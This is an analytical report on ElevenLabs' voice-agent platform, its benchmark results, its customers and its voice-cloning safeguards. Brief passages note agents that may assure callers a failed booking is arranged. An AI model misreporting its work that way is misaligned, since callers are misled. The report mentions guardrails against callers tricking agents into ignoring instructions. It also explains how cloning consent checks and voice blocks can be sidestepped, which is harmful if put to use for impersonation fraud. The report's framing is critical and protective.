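# The ElevenLabs Agents Platform and its cloned voices

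## What is the ElevenLabs Agents Platform, and how does an agent hold a conversation?

ElevenAgents is a commercial platform for building voice agents, which are programs that listen, decide what to say or do, and answer aloud in a live conversation, usually over the phone or on a website. It belongs to ElevenLabs, a London company founded in 2022 by Piotr Dąbkowski and Mati Staniszewski. Both grew up in Poland, and they reportedly got the idea from badly dubbed American films. ElevenLabs opened its text-to-speech software to the public in January 2023 and became known for that and for voice cloning, which produces synthetic speech that sounds like a particular person. Investors put in $500 million in February 2026 at a valuation of $11 billion, and an employee share sale that September valued the company at $22 billion.

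Customers were making agents with these voices before ElevenLabs sold a product for the purpose, according to Sam Sklar, the company's head of growth, in TechCrunch's *ElevenLabs now offers ability to build conversational AI agents* (2024). Sklar said those customers had the most trouble handling callers who interrupt and connecting the agent to a knowledge base, the documents that supply its facts, such as opening hours or a returns policy.

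### From Conversational AI to ElevenAgents

The product went on sale on 18 November 2024 as Conversational AI. ElevenLabs' *Introducing Conversational AI* describes a bundle of speech recognition, text-to-speech, a language model of the customer's choice and the company's own logic for handling turn-taking and interruptions. Customers could pick a voice from the library or clone their own, and could take phone calls through Twilio, a company that links software to the telephone network.

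Conversational AI 2.0 followed on 31 May 2025, a date that LatestLY takes from the company's post on X. In *Introducing ElevenLabs Conversational AI 2.0*, Marko, who leads engineering for the agents, lists a better turn-taking model, automatic detection of the caller's language, search over a customer's documents and outgoing calls in bulk. The post also has a table comparing the two versions, which lists the first as having no access to knowledge and taking only incoming calls. This seems to understate the first version, whose launch post had offered both a knowledge base and "outbound sales dialers". Version 2.0 probably improved on these cruder features by adding search across large document collections and built-in dialling.

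Later in 2025 ElevenLabs renamed the product ElevenLabs Agents, saying it now covered agents that type and take action as well as talk. The current name is ElevenAgents. Expressive Mode followed in February 2026. ElevenLabs' *Introducing Expressive Mode for ElevenAgents* describes it as two upgrades, a speech model with more emotional range and turn-taking that responds to how callers sound as well as to their words. The mode now uses a newer speech model, Eleven v4, which Staniszewski and Dabkowski (2026) launched on 28 September in *Introducing Eleven v4, our most emotive model*, along with a faster variant, Eleven v4 Turbo. On 20 October ElevenLabs added Eleven Realtime, a ready-tuned agent for developers who do not want to assemble the parts themselves, and soon opened it to every customer.

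### A call to move an appointment

*ElevenAgents*, the overview page of ElevenLabs' documentation, lists four core components: speech recognition, a language model, text-to-speech and a turn-taking model. These connect to the phone line and any outside systems the agent can use. To see what each part does, suppose a patient rings a clinic to move an appointment.

The call reaches the agent through Twilio or a SIP trunk, the standard way of carrying calls from an organisation's existing phone system over the internet. The conversation is then a stream of digital audio in each direction. If many patients ring at once, they wait in a queue, which since late November 2026 has held up to 400 callers per agent instead of 50. Earlier that month, ElevenLabs fixed a fault that had ended calls arriving through Amazon Connect, a call-centre service, whenever the agent paused.

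Suppose a patient says, "Hi, I need to move my appointment on Tuesday, um, the fifteenth." The speech recogniser turns the audio into text, first as provisional words and then as a final version of the whole segment. Most later steps depend on this text. If "fifteenth" is transcribed as "sixteenth", the language model will search for an appointment that does not exist, or find the wrong one. Misheard medical terms are more serious. Murphy (2026), in *Building the interaction layer for AI*, gives the example of cycloserine, a tuberculosis drug, and cyclosporine, which suppresses the immune system. ElevenLabs now offers a medical speech recogniser for agents. A clinic can also instruct the agent to read dates back before it changes anything.

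The "um" matters as well. Software that replied after a short silence might well interrupt between "Tuesday" and "the fifteenth". The platform therefore has a separate model for turn-taking, which means deciding when the other person has finished and when the agent should speak, wait or stop. The model receives the words so far and signals about how the patient spoke them, and it outputs a decision about timing. ElevenLabs' *Expressive mode* gives the example of "yeah", which can be a complete answer or the start of a longer one depending on how the caller says it.

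Builders can adjust how long an agent waits before speaking. ElevenLabs' *Conversation flow* suggests waiting five to ten seconds before prompting a silent caller in casual conversation, and ten to thirty seconds when people need time to think. It warns that short waits may cut callers off. In an older copy of that page, ElevenLabs recommends the "patient" setting, the slowest of three, for collecting phone numbers and addresses. The company's developer kit has a separate option for callers who are spelling something out, because the pauses between letters sound much like the end of a turn.

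Once the patient has finished speaking, the text goes to a language model of the sort that runs written chatbots, along with the system prompt (the clinic's standing instructions), the conversation so far and any relevant passages from the knowledge base. The model returns text, which is either a sentence to speak or a request to another program. Its typical fault is making things up. For example, if the patient asks whether there is a fee for a late change and the clinic's documents do not cover it, the model may invent a plausible one. Searching the documents first makes this less likely but cannot rule it out.

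To offer a new time, the language model has to check the clinic's calendar through a tool that the builder has connected. The model writes a structured request with the patient, the appointment and the possible days. The platform sends this to the booking system, which returns a list of free slots for the model to put into words. This step doesn't catch a misheard date, which can lead to a wrong booking. The request can also fail, and then it matters whether the agent admits it or assures the patient that everything is arranged. *Swift SDK v4*, a set of ElevenLabs release notes from late November 2026, includes a fix for one such problem, where a whole request could fail because nobody had filled in an optional detail.

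All this takes time, and silence on a phone line is uncomfortable. If the language model is slow, the agent can fill the gap with "Hmm…" or "Let me think…". The newest OpenAI models on the platform run at low reasoning effort unless the builder raises it, presumably because longer reasoning means a longer pause.

Text-to-speech then turns the reply into audio in the clinic's chosen voice. ElevenLabs reports a median delay of about 100 milliseconds for Eleven v4 Turbo. The language model can add tags for a laugh, a sigh or a slower pace, and each tag affects roughly the next four or five words. A poorly chosen tag could give a worried patient an answer in a cheerful tone. According to the November release notes, ElevenLabs also had to stop agents from reading aloud internal references to their own instructions, and one version of Realtime from speaking a tool request to the caller.

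The agent has said "Thursday at nine, Friday at" when the patient interrupts with "Friday, but later in the day." Stopping at every sound would be simple but would work poorly, because basic voice detectors also react to coughs, sighs and the "mm-hmm" of someone who is only following along, as LiveKit's *Solving unwanted interruptions with Adaptive Interruption Handling* explains. LiveKit, which makes software for voice agents, counts this among the hardest problems in the field. When the interruption is real, the agent has to stop speaking and discard the audio it had ready. The patient's new words then go through the same steps of recognition, turn-taking, language model, calendar and speech. The agent offers Friday at four, reads the date back and makes the change.

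### Cascaded and fused designs

In a cascaded architecture like this one, separate components turn speech into text, choose a reply in text, and turn the reply into speech. A fused model is a single network that takes in audio and produces audio without a separate text step. In late 2024, Tom's Guide's *ElevenLabs drops new conversational AI* drew this distinction between the new product and ChatGPT's Advanced Voice, which worked on speech directly.

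ElevenLabs' *Cascaded vs Fused Models* arranges five designs on a scale from cascaded to fused. The first is a plain chain that passes on only words. ElevenLabs places its own agents second, as "advanced cascaded". In this design, the language model sends instructions on delivery, such as "reassuringly", along with the words. The third, a hybrid, feeds features of the caller's voice straight into the language model but keeps text-to-speech separate. The last two are fused, one handling a single turn at a time and the other listening and speaking at once.

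Keeping text in the middle makes an agent's mistakes easier to trace. If the clinic's cascaded agent moves the wrong appointment, staff can compare the transcript with the recording. If the patient said "fifteenth" and the transcript has "sixteenth", the recogniser was at fault. If the transcript is right but the booking request is wrong, the language model was at fault. Kim (2026) makes the same point about telling a misheard word from a wrong decision in *Introducing Eleven Realtime*. A fused model leaves much less to examine between the incoming and outgoing audio.

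The clinic can also intervene at the text stage. A guardrail, which is an automatic check on what an agent may say, can check a sentence before text-to-speech voices it and block it if, for instance, it gives advice about doses. The platform then records which guardrail was triggered and why. Other software can strip names and account numbers from the stored text. Because the parts are separate, the clinic can replace the language model without changing the voice.

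The transcript leaves out the caller's tone. A patient who says "I'm fine" in a shaking voice produces the same two words as one who means it, and ElevenLabs acknowledges that a cascade recovers such cues only in part. Its newer turn-taking does use the sound of the caller's voice. This helps the conversation, but the transcript no longer contains everything that shaped the agent's behaviour, so someone reading it afterwards may be unable to tell why the agent spoke too soon.

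The other traditional drawback of a cascade is latency, the delay between the end of a person's speech and the start of the agent's reply. Kim acknowledges that every handoff in a cascade used to add to it. Panaversity's *Voice AI Architectures*, a teaching text, gives rough figures of 500 to 800 milliseconds for a cascade and 200 to 300 for a fused model. Amazon, which sells a fused model called Nova Sonic, argues in *Building real-time voice assistants with Amazon Nova Sonic compared to cascading architectures* (copied by HKU SPACE AI Hub) that each component of a cascade also needs its own computing resources, monitoring and maintenance, and that this gets harder as calls multiply.

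Both companies are arguing for their own products. Readers don't need to trust ElevenLabs much to accept its argument about inspection, since anyone can check whether a system produces readable text along the way. ElevenLabs also claims that fused models reason less well than the best language models, but that depends on the particular products compared and could become outdated with the next release.

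ElevenLabs sells Eleven Realtime as speech-to-speech, but it is a cascade whose parts ElevenLabs has tuned together. A developer sends audio in, gets audio back, and names only one model in the code. Kim openly says that it is a cascade, and defends the label by what the customer receives and by the fact that testers can rank the system on the same leaderboards as fused models. Kim also maintains that the tuning has removed the extra delay that cascades used to have, and reports an average wait of about 0.6 seconds before the agent speaks. Because of this design, a clinic can still use guardrails and the removal of personal details on a Realtime agent, but the language model does not receive the patient's tone directly.

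### What the builder controls

Realtime comes with most decisions about timing already made. In the configurable version, the builder makes them, along with nearly every other decision. The builder can choose a voice from a library of more than 10,000, according to the documentation (Kim says 17,000), or use a clone of a real person's voice. The language model can be one the platform offers or the customer's own. In late November, ElevenLabs added OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol and Astra and two versions of Google's Gemini 4.

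The chosen model will not always be available. OpenAI's older GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models shut down in January 2027, and ElevenLabs will move agents that still use them to a newer model, GPT-6 Luna, redirecting a tenth of requests from 15 December 2026 and all of them from 9 January 2027. If a clinic tested its agent on GPT-4o and has not changed it since, a different model will answer its patients with the same voice and instructions.

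Two features control the course of a conversation. A workflow is a diagram of steps (talk, use a tool, transfer, end the call) with conditions that determine which comes next. A Procedure is a set of instructions for one task, with a trigger, and the agent loads it only when that task comes up. *Introducing Procedures in ElevenAgents* (Goodman and Waingankar, 2026) compares Procedures to the standard operating procedures that employees follow. A company can upload its existing operating procedures, and the platform will convert them into a draft. The post, dated 30 June, described the feature as an alpha, or early test version, but ElevenLabs has since made it generally available.

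Procedures can be structured or free-form. A structured procedure runs fixed steps in order, while a free-form one lets the agent adapt the wording and sequence. The structured form suits a task like moving an appointment, where the agent should confirm who is calling, find the appointment, offer times, and read back the choice before changing the booking. The free-form one suits a conversation that can go in several directions, such as finding out why somebody's internet connection has failed. An agent that has a workflow can also use either kind.

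A workflow can override an agent's usual conversation settings. For example, when a workflow transfers a caller from one specialised sub-agent to another and the second speaks immediately, the caller cannot interrupt the second sub-agent's first reply unless the builder has allowed it. If the clinic had split its agent this way, our patient might have had to listen to the full list of times.

The builder can give the agent rules for transferring calls to a person's phone number, each with its own condition. For example, the agent could handle requests for new appointments but transfer a caller who mentions chest pain to a nurse. On Genesys, a call-centre system, the agent can also hand over a written conversation and tell the customer when a person joins.

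Agents can also place calls. Marko describes Batch Calling as a way to start many calls at once, for alerts, surveys or personalised messages to a long contact list. Since late November, an outside AI assistant connected to a customer's account has also been able to place a single call with a custom opening line. The customer chooses whom to call and which voice they hear.

### Features that ElevenLabs has only previewed

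At a company event in New York on 11 November 2026, Staniszewski previewed three additions, which Murphy describes largely in the future tense. One of them, Interaction Engine, would manage turn-taking and interruptions, which the platform already does. It would also pick a language model for each part of a conversation, using a cheap one for routine questions and a stronger one when the task gets difficult.

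Memory would let an agent recognise a returning customer who has proved their identity and recall earlier conversations. After each call, it would condense what the customer said into a structured record, which it would update the next time. In Murphy's example, a phone subscriber mentions a move planned for March, and when they ring again in April, the agent asks whether to transfer the service to the new address. For a clinic, the record might usefully include a patient's preferred language or the hours when they can talk.

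Routines would automate the work before, during and after a call. Murphy mentions reminding patients of a visit and offering a cancelled slot to people on a waiting list. The call above lacks this last step, since the patient has moved to Friday but nobody has yet been offered the Tuesday appointment. ElevenLabs' release notes up to late November list the new language models, the medical speech recogniser and the longer call queue, but not a release of Interaction Engine, Memory or Routines.

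## How well do the agents work, and who uses them?

In outside tests, ElevenLabs' newest agents answer quickly and rarely talk over people, but they succeed less than half the time on a demanding set of customer-service tasks. Most of these tests come from Artificial Analysis, a company that measures and ranks AI models. In October 2026 it tested both versions of Eleven Realtime, ElevenLabs' ready-tuned agent. ElevenLabs sells the Mini version for low-cost everyday conversation and the Max version for customer support and other multi-step work.

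### Reasoning, speed and timing

Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech Benchmarking Methodology* describes Big Bench Audio as 1,000 recorded questions in four equal groups. Depending on the group, the system has to judge whether an argument is valid, work out whether a set of directions leads back to the starting point, count objects in a list, or decide who is telling the truth when several people accuse one another of lying. Synthetic voices read the questions, and another AI model marks the spoken answers. Max got 98.8% right and Mini 75.9%. Nobody interrupts or changes their mind, so for a cascaded agent the benchmark mostly tests the language model.

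On the same questions, Max began speaking after 0.57 seconds on average and Mini after 0.62. Kim wrote in October that no model on the leaderboard was both faster and more accurate than Max. This was still true in early December, but only just, according to Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech AI Model & Provider Leaderboard*. Google's Gemini 4 Live starts after 0.39 seconds and answers 98.3% of the questions correctly. StepAudio 3 Realtime is slightly more accurate than Max but takes almost nine seconds to start.

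Full-Duplex-Bench tests conversational timing by measuring how often a system stays quiet during a pause, speaks when its turn comes, handles a real interruption, and carries on when the listener only says "mm-hmm". Max scored 94.1% and Mini 95.8%, close to Gemini 4 Live at 94.5% and a little below SpaceXAI's Grok Voice 3.0 at 97.0%. Cascades have long been criticized for clumsy timing, and these scores suggest that ElevenLabs has largely fixed this. Mini's small lead over Max makes sense, since a stronger language model does not help an agent judge when somebody has finished speaking.

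### Smooth conversations and failed tasks

In the Speech Agent Arena, paid participants hold the same conversation with two anonymous systems and choose the one they prefer. Fifteen of the 35 scenarios require the agent to complete a task, such as booking a dental check-up for Tuesday at 9:30, or for the earliest available morning if that slot is taken. Artificial Analysis counts a task as completed only if the agent sends the right final request to the booking software. In October, Max completed 87.1% of these tasks, while Mini, though better at timing, completed 60.3%.

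A conversation can sound finished even though the necessary request failed, because the caller doesn't hear the request, which may contain the wrong date or never go out. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing the Speech Agent Arena* (2026) reports such conversations. One version of Gemini 3.1 Flash Live was the participants' favourite in August 2026 but completed only 74.6% of its tasks. Grok Voice Think Fast 2.0 had the best completion rate, 94.7%, but came ninth for preference in Artificial Analysis' *Speech Agent Arena Leaderboard*.

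ElevenLabs' standard agent, which predates Realtime, completed 90.5% of tasks in the same round, with a margin of error from about 87% to 93%. Max's latest figure of 88.5% falls inside that range, so Realtime has not clearly improved on the older agent at completing tasks. People do seem to like Max more, giving it a preference rating of 993 against 937 for the older agent, on a scale like the one used in chess. Grok Voice 3.0 is rated 1,062, which means people would choose it over Max about six times in ten.

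A harder test, τ-Voice, comes from Sierra, which makes customer-service agents. *τ-Voice* argues that earlier tests measured conversation and task completion separately, so it tests them together. A simulated customer calls an airline, a shop or a phone company, and the agent must follow the company's policies while using its systems. In the first version, the customers include an impatient suburban woman, a woman in her eighties who needs help with technology, and a man from Dhaka with a strong accent on a line that sounds distant. The agent passes only if the company's database ends up in the one correct state.

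On τ-Voice, Max passed 47.6% of the time and Mini 46.8%. Kim's October post doesn't include a τ-Voice score, but Artificial Analysis had listed both by 16 November. These scores are oddly close, given that Max is much better at reasoning and at Arena tasks. Both may fail because of something they share, such as a speech recogniser that mistranscribes order numbers, but the scores alone are not enough to confirm this.

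The table gives Artificial Analysis' scores as of early December. The τ-Voice column appears to use the first version of the test, whose scores are not comparable with those from the second.

| System | Big Bench Audio | Full-Duplex-Bench | Arena tasks | τ-Voice | Seconds before speaking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eleven Realtime Max | 98.8% | 94.1% | 88.5% | 47.6% | 0.57 |
| Eleven Realtime Mini | 75.9% | 95.8% | 59.9% | 46.8% | 0.62 |
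| Gemini 4 Live (High) | 98.3% | 94.5% | 90.8% | 75.0% | 0.39 |
| Grok Voice 3.0 | 98.5% | 97.0% | 94.8% | 71.6% | 0.81 |
| OpenAI GPT-Live-1 (Astra) | 90.1% | 94.9% | 88.3% | 74.5% | 1.34 |
| Phonic 1.1 (High) | 99.5% | – | 93.0% | 82.8% | 0.80 |

Two other studies used simulated phone calls before Eleven Realtime came out. In *VAmoS Bench* (2026), published in July, ElevenLabs' agent completed 67.3% of its calls, compared with 63.1% across all agents. More than 98% of the 3,300 calls connected, so most failures happened during the conversation or while the agent was carrying out the request. ElevenLabs' agent interrupted the caller about 27 times per hundred calls. Gemini 3.1 Flash Live interrupted twice per hundred calls and completed 62.3% of its calls.

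The harder sequel, *VAmoS Part Deux* (2026), followed in September. ElevenLabs completed 36.4% of calls, compared with 44.7% for the best system and 29.1% for the whole field. Background noise greatly reduced completion rates, and with a television on, nine of the systems completed fewer than 5% of calls. ElevenLabs' typical delay was 2.18 seconds, compared with 1.19 in July, so callers on a real phone line may wait much longer than the half-second in the Realtime tests.

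### Growth in use

When ElevenLabs renamed the product in 2025, it counted more than 2 million agents created since launch and more than 33 million conversations that year. The agent total is a poor measure of use because it includes abandoned drafts and agents that customers have stopped using. The two figures average out to about 16 conversations per agent for the year, so many agents probably handled few or none.

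The number of conversations is a better measure. The product still had its old name at the end of May 2025, so the 33 million conversations took between 22 and 52 weeks, an average of 0.6 to 1.5 million a week. On 30 September 2026, ElevenLabs (2026) reported more than 15 million a week, three times the level in February. This is at least ten times the 2025 average and possibly more than twenty times. The company's count presumably includes callers who hung up or asked for a person, so it measures how busy the agents are rather than how many problems they solved.

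### Government hotlines

Ukraine's State Employment Service uses an agent on its phone line for people looking for work or claiming support. The agent answers general questions in Ukrainian. For other questions, it checks that an operator is free, then transfers the caller with a summary of the conversation. During air raid alerts, when staff go to shelters, it takes every call. It has no access to case files, so it cannot tell a caller when a payment will arrive.

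ElevenLabs' *Transforming Ukraine's employment services with AI voice agents* reports that the voice agent took 2,698 calls in the first 80 days, about a quarter of the line's total. The average time to an answer fell from 30–40 seconds to 18. The agent fully handled about 20% of routine questions. ElevenLabs reports a factual error rate below 2% but doesn't say who checked the answers.

More than 20% of all calls came outside working hours, when nobody had answered them before, so most of the agent's calls would otherwise have gone unanswered. This benefits callers, but it is weak evidence about how the agent compares with a trained operator. The pilot was also small, at about 34 calls a day. *Ministry of Economy Launches Ukraine's First AI Voice Assistant* (Ministry of Economy of Ukraine, 2026) confirms the main figures and describes a plan to go from around 4,000 calls a month to 80,000.

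Czech hotlines are much busier, with about 5,000 calls a day on the country's benefits and employment lines, according to ElevenLabs' *Voice AI for Greece*. The agents resolve most of these calls without staff. *Virtuální asistentka Eva*, a presentation by the Czech Labour Office and Microsoft (Kantorová and Koudele, 2026), gives similar numbers for a phone assistant named Eva. It reports that Eva handles 4,342 calls a day and that AI takes 90% of calls. The slides do not mention ElevenLabs, so it is uncertain whether this is the same service. They list distrust of AI and the difficulty of official language among the risks.

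In its September post, ElevenLabs named Greece among the governments that had "rolled out" its agents. The two sides had signed a memorandum of understanding in May. At the time, the Greek Prime Minister's Office (2026) described voice features on the Gov.gr portal as a goal, and ElevenLabs wrote of "exploring" the use of voice AI in government call centres. A working service may have opened over the summer, but the May announcements contain no results.

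### Insurers and other companies

Admiral, a British insurance group that also lends money, uses an agent for customers who want to know how much it would cost to pay off a loan early. One part of the agent confirms the caller's identity. Another checks whether the caller is vulnerable or behind on payments, and sends those callers to a priority queue for human staff. The agent tells the other callers the cost.

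The call takes about two and a half minutes with the agent and about five with a member of staff, according to Muntean's *Webinar Recap*, which reports on a session with Admiral's AI team. Dan Clark, who helps lead that team, attributes the saving to the agent's direct connection to Admiral's systems, since staff have to wait for old software to load each screen. Admiral might have saved much of the time by giving its staff the same connection. The agent also gets the easier callers, because vulnerable callers go to staff.

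Customers who stay with the agent nearly always rate it four or five out of five. These ratings exclude customers who asked for a person or had to be transferred, who are the most likely to be unhappy. Dominika Kampa, Admiral's head of generative AI, says customers who do not trust the agent ask for a human within seconds. Admiral separately tracks whether customers got the quote they called for and whether the call went to a person. Kampa's team warns that an agent can easily end a conversation quickly without solving the customer's problem.

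MyPlanAdvocate, an American insurance broker, uses agents to answer about 210,000 calls a month and pass promising callers to licensed salespeople. ElevenLabs reports in a customer story that these callers buy at twice the earlier rate. The agents screen out people who were unlikely to buy, so the rate would rise even if total sales did not. The screening may still save the salespeople time, which seems to be much of its purpose.

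Finch Legal's agents call insurance companies to open claims and request records. Mitul Galani of Finch told ElevenLabs that the success rate rose from 59% to 93% "on the exact same calls". Using the same calls makes this a better comparison than most, but it is still a customer's own figure in a vendor's advertisement. Insurance staff had given short answers to agents that sounded too rigid, or had sent the call elsewhere. The advertised drop of 7,000 missed calls a month for the City of Midland, Texas, is still only a projection by ElevenLabs.

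### Are voice agents faster than chat agents?

ElevenLabs' September post also reports that voice agents resolve issues 31% faster than chat agents on average, based on the company's analysis of its customers' conversations. The post gives no sample size, definition of a resolved issue or breakdown of the issues.

The last omission matters most, because people choose how to get in touch. Someone who wants opening hours may call, while someone disputing a bill may prefer chat so they can attach documents and keep a record. If so, the phone agents would get shorter cases and finish sooner without being any better. But urgent and complicated problems could instead go to the phone, and then 31% would understate the advantage of voice.

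Resolution times are also hard to compare, because a person on the phone has to keep talking, whereas someone in a chat window may step away between messages. Counting those gaps makes chat look slow, even if the customer spent less effort on it. A fair test would randomly assign customers with the same problem to voice or chat, and would count failures and repeat contacts as well as minutes. Sierra designed τ-Voice so that researchers can compare voice and text agents on the same tasks, although with simulated customers. Until ElevenLabs publishes a similar comparison, its 31% figure is best read as a description of its customers' traffic.

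### Price and revenue

Artificial Analysis lists both Eleven Realtime models at $4.80 per hour of audio, or 8 cents a minute. A ten-minute call costs about 80 cents, probably plus the phone company's charges. *VAmoS Bench* found a similar rate for ElevenLabs' earlier agent, about 11 cents for a typical call of 78 seconds. Ten minutes would cost 80 cents on Grok Voice 3.0, about 97 cents on GPT-Live-1 with Astra, and only 14 cents on Gemini 3.8 Live. Gemini completes 94.6% of tasks on Arena but 30.1% on τ-Voice. Both companies and fraudsters can afford to call thousands of people at these prices.

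ElevenLabs' annual recurring revenue, the yearly value of its current subscriptions and contracts, reached $700 million in November 2026, up from $600 million in September, according to *ElevenLabs is in early talks to raise at a $33B valuation* (Stanciuc, 2026). Businesses account for 55% of revenue. The proposed valuation, for a funding round planned for early 2027, is $33 billion, compared with $22 billion in September. The article relies on Bloomberg's unnamed sources, and ElevenLabs declined to comment.

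## What stops someone from cloning a voice without permission?

Little stops someone from cloning a private person's voice without permission. ElevenLabs' quicker cloning product works from a short recording, and users only have to confirm that they have permission. The slower product requires users to prove that the voice is their own. Most of the other safeguards protect famous people or take effect after the clone exists.

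### Instant and Professional Voice Cloning

Instant Voice Cloning involves no training. ElevenLabs' *Voice cloning* explains that the speech model adjusts its output to match the recording each time it speaks. The clone is ready immediately, but it picks up background noise from the recording, and a voice cloned from calm narration may sound different when it expresses strong emotion.

Professional Voice Cloning fine-tunes the model, adjusting its internal settings using a much larger set of recordings. These clones are more consistent and handle emotion better. In *Instant vs. Professional Voice Cloning*, a guide on the company's website, Limebear calls them "virtually indistinguishable" from the speaker.

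The table combines the audio requirements in ElevenLabs' *Instant Voice Cloning* with prices that Fora Soft, a software developer, checked in November 2026.

| | Instant | Professional |
|---|---|---|
| Audio | At least 10 seconds, ideally 1–2 minutes | 30 minutes to 3 hours |
| Waiting time | Moments | Usually 3–6 hours |
| Cheapest plan | $6 a month | $22 a month |
| Proof of consent | The user confirms having the right and consent | The user reads a script aloud, and software compares the voices |

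ElevenLabs' pages are inconsistent about the last row. *Voice cloning* describes a verification step for both products. But for instant cloning, ElevenLabs' instructions and Limebear's comparison mention only the confirmation, and ElevenLabs' *Safety* page mentions technical verification only for professional clones. An instant clone probably needs only the confirmation.

The rules for professional clones are also stricter. According to ElevenLabs' *Voice Cloning* help page, users can clone only their own voice, even if someone else has agreed to be cloned. An actor who wants a company's agent to use their voice has to create the clone on their own account and share it.

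An agent can use either an instant or a professional clone. Limebear suggests instant clones for voice agents, and Hodnett's *Voice Cloning* explains how to use one on Chipp, an outside platform for building AI apps. ElevenLabs recommends a professional clone when the voice represents a real person in a finished product, but it gives quality as the reason. Someone can therefore give an agent another person's voice after passing only the weaker check, the one for instant clones.

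### Checks before the clone exists

Someone who wants to clone a former colleague's voice from a minute of online video first has to pay, because the free plan does not include cloning. Fortune's *AI firm ElevenLabs bans account for Biden audio deepfake* (2024) reported that cloning already required a credit card. That may put off a prankster who doesn't want their name on the account, but it won't stop someone using a stolen card. The price will deter almost nobody, since ElevenLabs was offering the first month for $1 in November.

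ElevenLabs also vets customers when they sign up, which may catch people or businesses that already look suspicious. But a first-time offender with an ordinary email address and a working card probably looks like any other customer.

The strongest check is the voice CAPTCHA. ElevenLabs' *Strengthening and protecting elections* (2026) describes it as comparing the uploaded sample with a live recording of the user reading a newly generated script. Someone who has only the colleague's video should fail. ElevenLabs acknowledges that the check guarantees only that the user was present and took part, not that the recording belongs to them. The bigger weakness is that the person in our example can avoid this check by choosing an instant clone.

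The same check may not suit every clone. A person who has lost their speech to illness cannot read a script aloud and may have only old recordings. A company may want to clone a presenter who has agreed but is not at the computer. The presenter could still record a short statement of consent, which would be much harder to fake than a ticked box.

Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* called for this sort of check in March 2025. IT Brew's *Popular AI voice cloning softwares lack proper safeguards against misuse* (2025) describes how the American consumer group tried to clone an employee's voice from existing audio. ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo required only a ticked box or a similar declaration. Descript and Resemble AI had somewhat better protection. Descript asked for a recorded consent statement, but Consumer Reports said this was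 easy to get around.

The test used only one employee's voice, but that is enough to show that a tick box does not verify consent. The test could not show whether ElevenLabs would have caught someone who later used the clone for fraud.

Biometric Update's *Hi mom, it's me* reports that ElevenLabs replied by citing signed metadata, customer screening, the voice CAPTCHA and its block on well-known voices. None of these shows whether a private person has agreed to an instant clone. ElevenLabs has since adopted a watermark, which may help people identify a clone afterwards, but it still uses the tick box.

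Since September 2026, Speechify's cloning service for developers has required the speaker to read out a phrase that Speechify issues, and the developer submits the recording as proof of consent. Previously, a name and an email address were enough. Speechify gave developers less notice than usual because, according to its *Migrating voice cloning consent*, unchecked cloning is "a safety liability". ElevenLabs could presumably add a similar step without making users wait hours for a clone.

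ElevenLabs also screens uploaded samples against its no-go voices, which belong to people at high risk of impersonation. GZERO Media's *Hello, yes, this is Scott's AI voice speaking* traces the policy to February 2024, when ElevenLabs responded to the fake Biden robocall by barring users from cloning the voices of American and British candidates for president or prime minister. The block now also covers other public officials, political candidates and celebrities. In 2024, 404 Media's *ElevenLabs Block on Cloning Biden's Voice Easily Bypassed* reported that the block on cloning Joe Biden's voice did not work in tests.

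ElevenLabs says it keeps improving the screening, so the 2024 result may be out of date. Even if the screening now works perfectly, it will not recognise the voice of the former colleague, a relative or the head of a small firm. A relative's or boss's voice would be more useful than a celebrity's for deceiving a family or an accounts department.

### Rules and monitoring

ElevenLabs' *Prohibited Use Policy*, last updated on 9 October 2026, still applies to the user once the clone exists. It also covers people who reach the technology through a reseller or another company's app, and a failed attempt to break the rules counts as a violation. Government bodies need written approval before they use the service. The version of the policy that Fora Soft read in May banned fraudulent impersonation, voter suppression and imitations of candidates or officials, even if the user claimed to have permission.

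Written rules mainly influence people with something to lose, such as a business that depends on its account. For everyone else, ElevenLabs relies on automated systems that look for content such as scams, hate speech and child sexual abuse. These systems can block some content before the audio is generated and refer other cases to human reviewers.

Software that monitors scripts will tend to catch crude scams and miss ones that sound like everyday conversation. A script asking for a bank password should be fairly easy to spot. But "Hi, it's me, can you ring me back?" is an ordinary message that becomes part of a fraud only because of whose voice it is in and who receives it, and the software can't determine either from the script.

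ElevenLabs says it can trace any audio from its models to the account that generated it. Users cannot download a clone as a file, so each new sentence normally has to pass through the company's systems. Tracing should deter anyone who has used their own name and card, but an account opened with stolen details may not lead to the right person. Someone also has to notice the clip and report it, which is far more likely with a political robocall than with a voicemail to one family.

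ElevenLabs's final steps are a ban, for persistent or serious violators, and a referral to the police. It also has a form for people who believe their voice has been used without consent. A ban will hurt a business more than an individual who can open another account. The police may be a stronger deterrent if they can reach the offender. The colleague has to find out about the clone before either measure can help.

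### Rules for agents

Customers who build agents must also tell people that they are dealing with AI. ElevenLabs' *Disclosure requirements* says this notice must come immediately before the conversation and state that ElevenLabs and the language model's provider may receive a recording. On a phone call, the agent can open with "Hi, I'm an AI assistant" and a sentence about recording. ElevenLabs' older guidelines, *Safety framework for AI voice agents*, also call for disclosure at the start.

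A company can meet the notice requirement without disclosing that the voice is a clone or whose it is. For example, it could clone its director's voice and introduce the agent as an AI assistant. ElevenLabs makes the customer responsible for complying, and a customer who wants to pass the agent off as a real person will leave the notice out.

Agents can also have guardrails, which work on the text of a conversation. ElevenLabs' *Our layered safety framework for AI agents* describes one that can end a call when someone tries to trick the agent into ignoring its instructions. Others keep the agent on topic, screen its replies for sensitive content or apply the customer's own rules. When a reply breaks a rule, the agent can try again, transfer the call to a person or hang up.

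The customer writes the agent's instructions and chooses which guardrails to turn on. This suits an honest company, which mainly worries about manipulative callers and mistakes by the language model. It does little to protect the public from a dishonest customer, who can leave the guardrails off. The public then depends on ElevenLabs' general monitoring.

ElevenLabs says it meets AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents under which independent evaluators run simulated attacks every quarter. This is useful evidence about whether agents resist manipulation, but not about whether the person behind a cloned voice gave consent. A case study on the website of NIST, the American standards agency, is weaker evidence. On its *Use Cases* page, NIST invites organisations to submit such documents and says it does not validate or endorse them. ElevenLabs (2026) probably wrote the study, since its links and contact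 address are all the company's own.

ElevenLabs' *TCPA Compliance* tells customers to get consent before their agents call people in the United States, and to get it in writing for marketing calls. It also covers calling hours, do-not-call lists, naming the company at the start of the call and keeping records of consent. The agent should be able to recognise when someone asks for the calls to stop. Customers have to put this legal guidance into practice themselves. A company that uploads a contact list without permission has broken the rules, but the guide describes no check that would stop the calls.

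### Can people identify a clone afterwards?

ElevenLabs has offered its AI Speech Classifier to the public since 2023. Anyone can upload a recording on the *AI Speech Classifier* page without signing in. The software examines the first minute and estimates the probability that the recording came from ElevenLabs. At launch, ElevenLabs reported more than 99% accuracy on unmodified audio and more than 90% after some kinds of compression or added echo.

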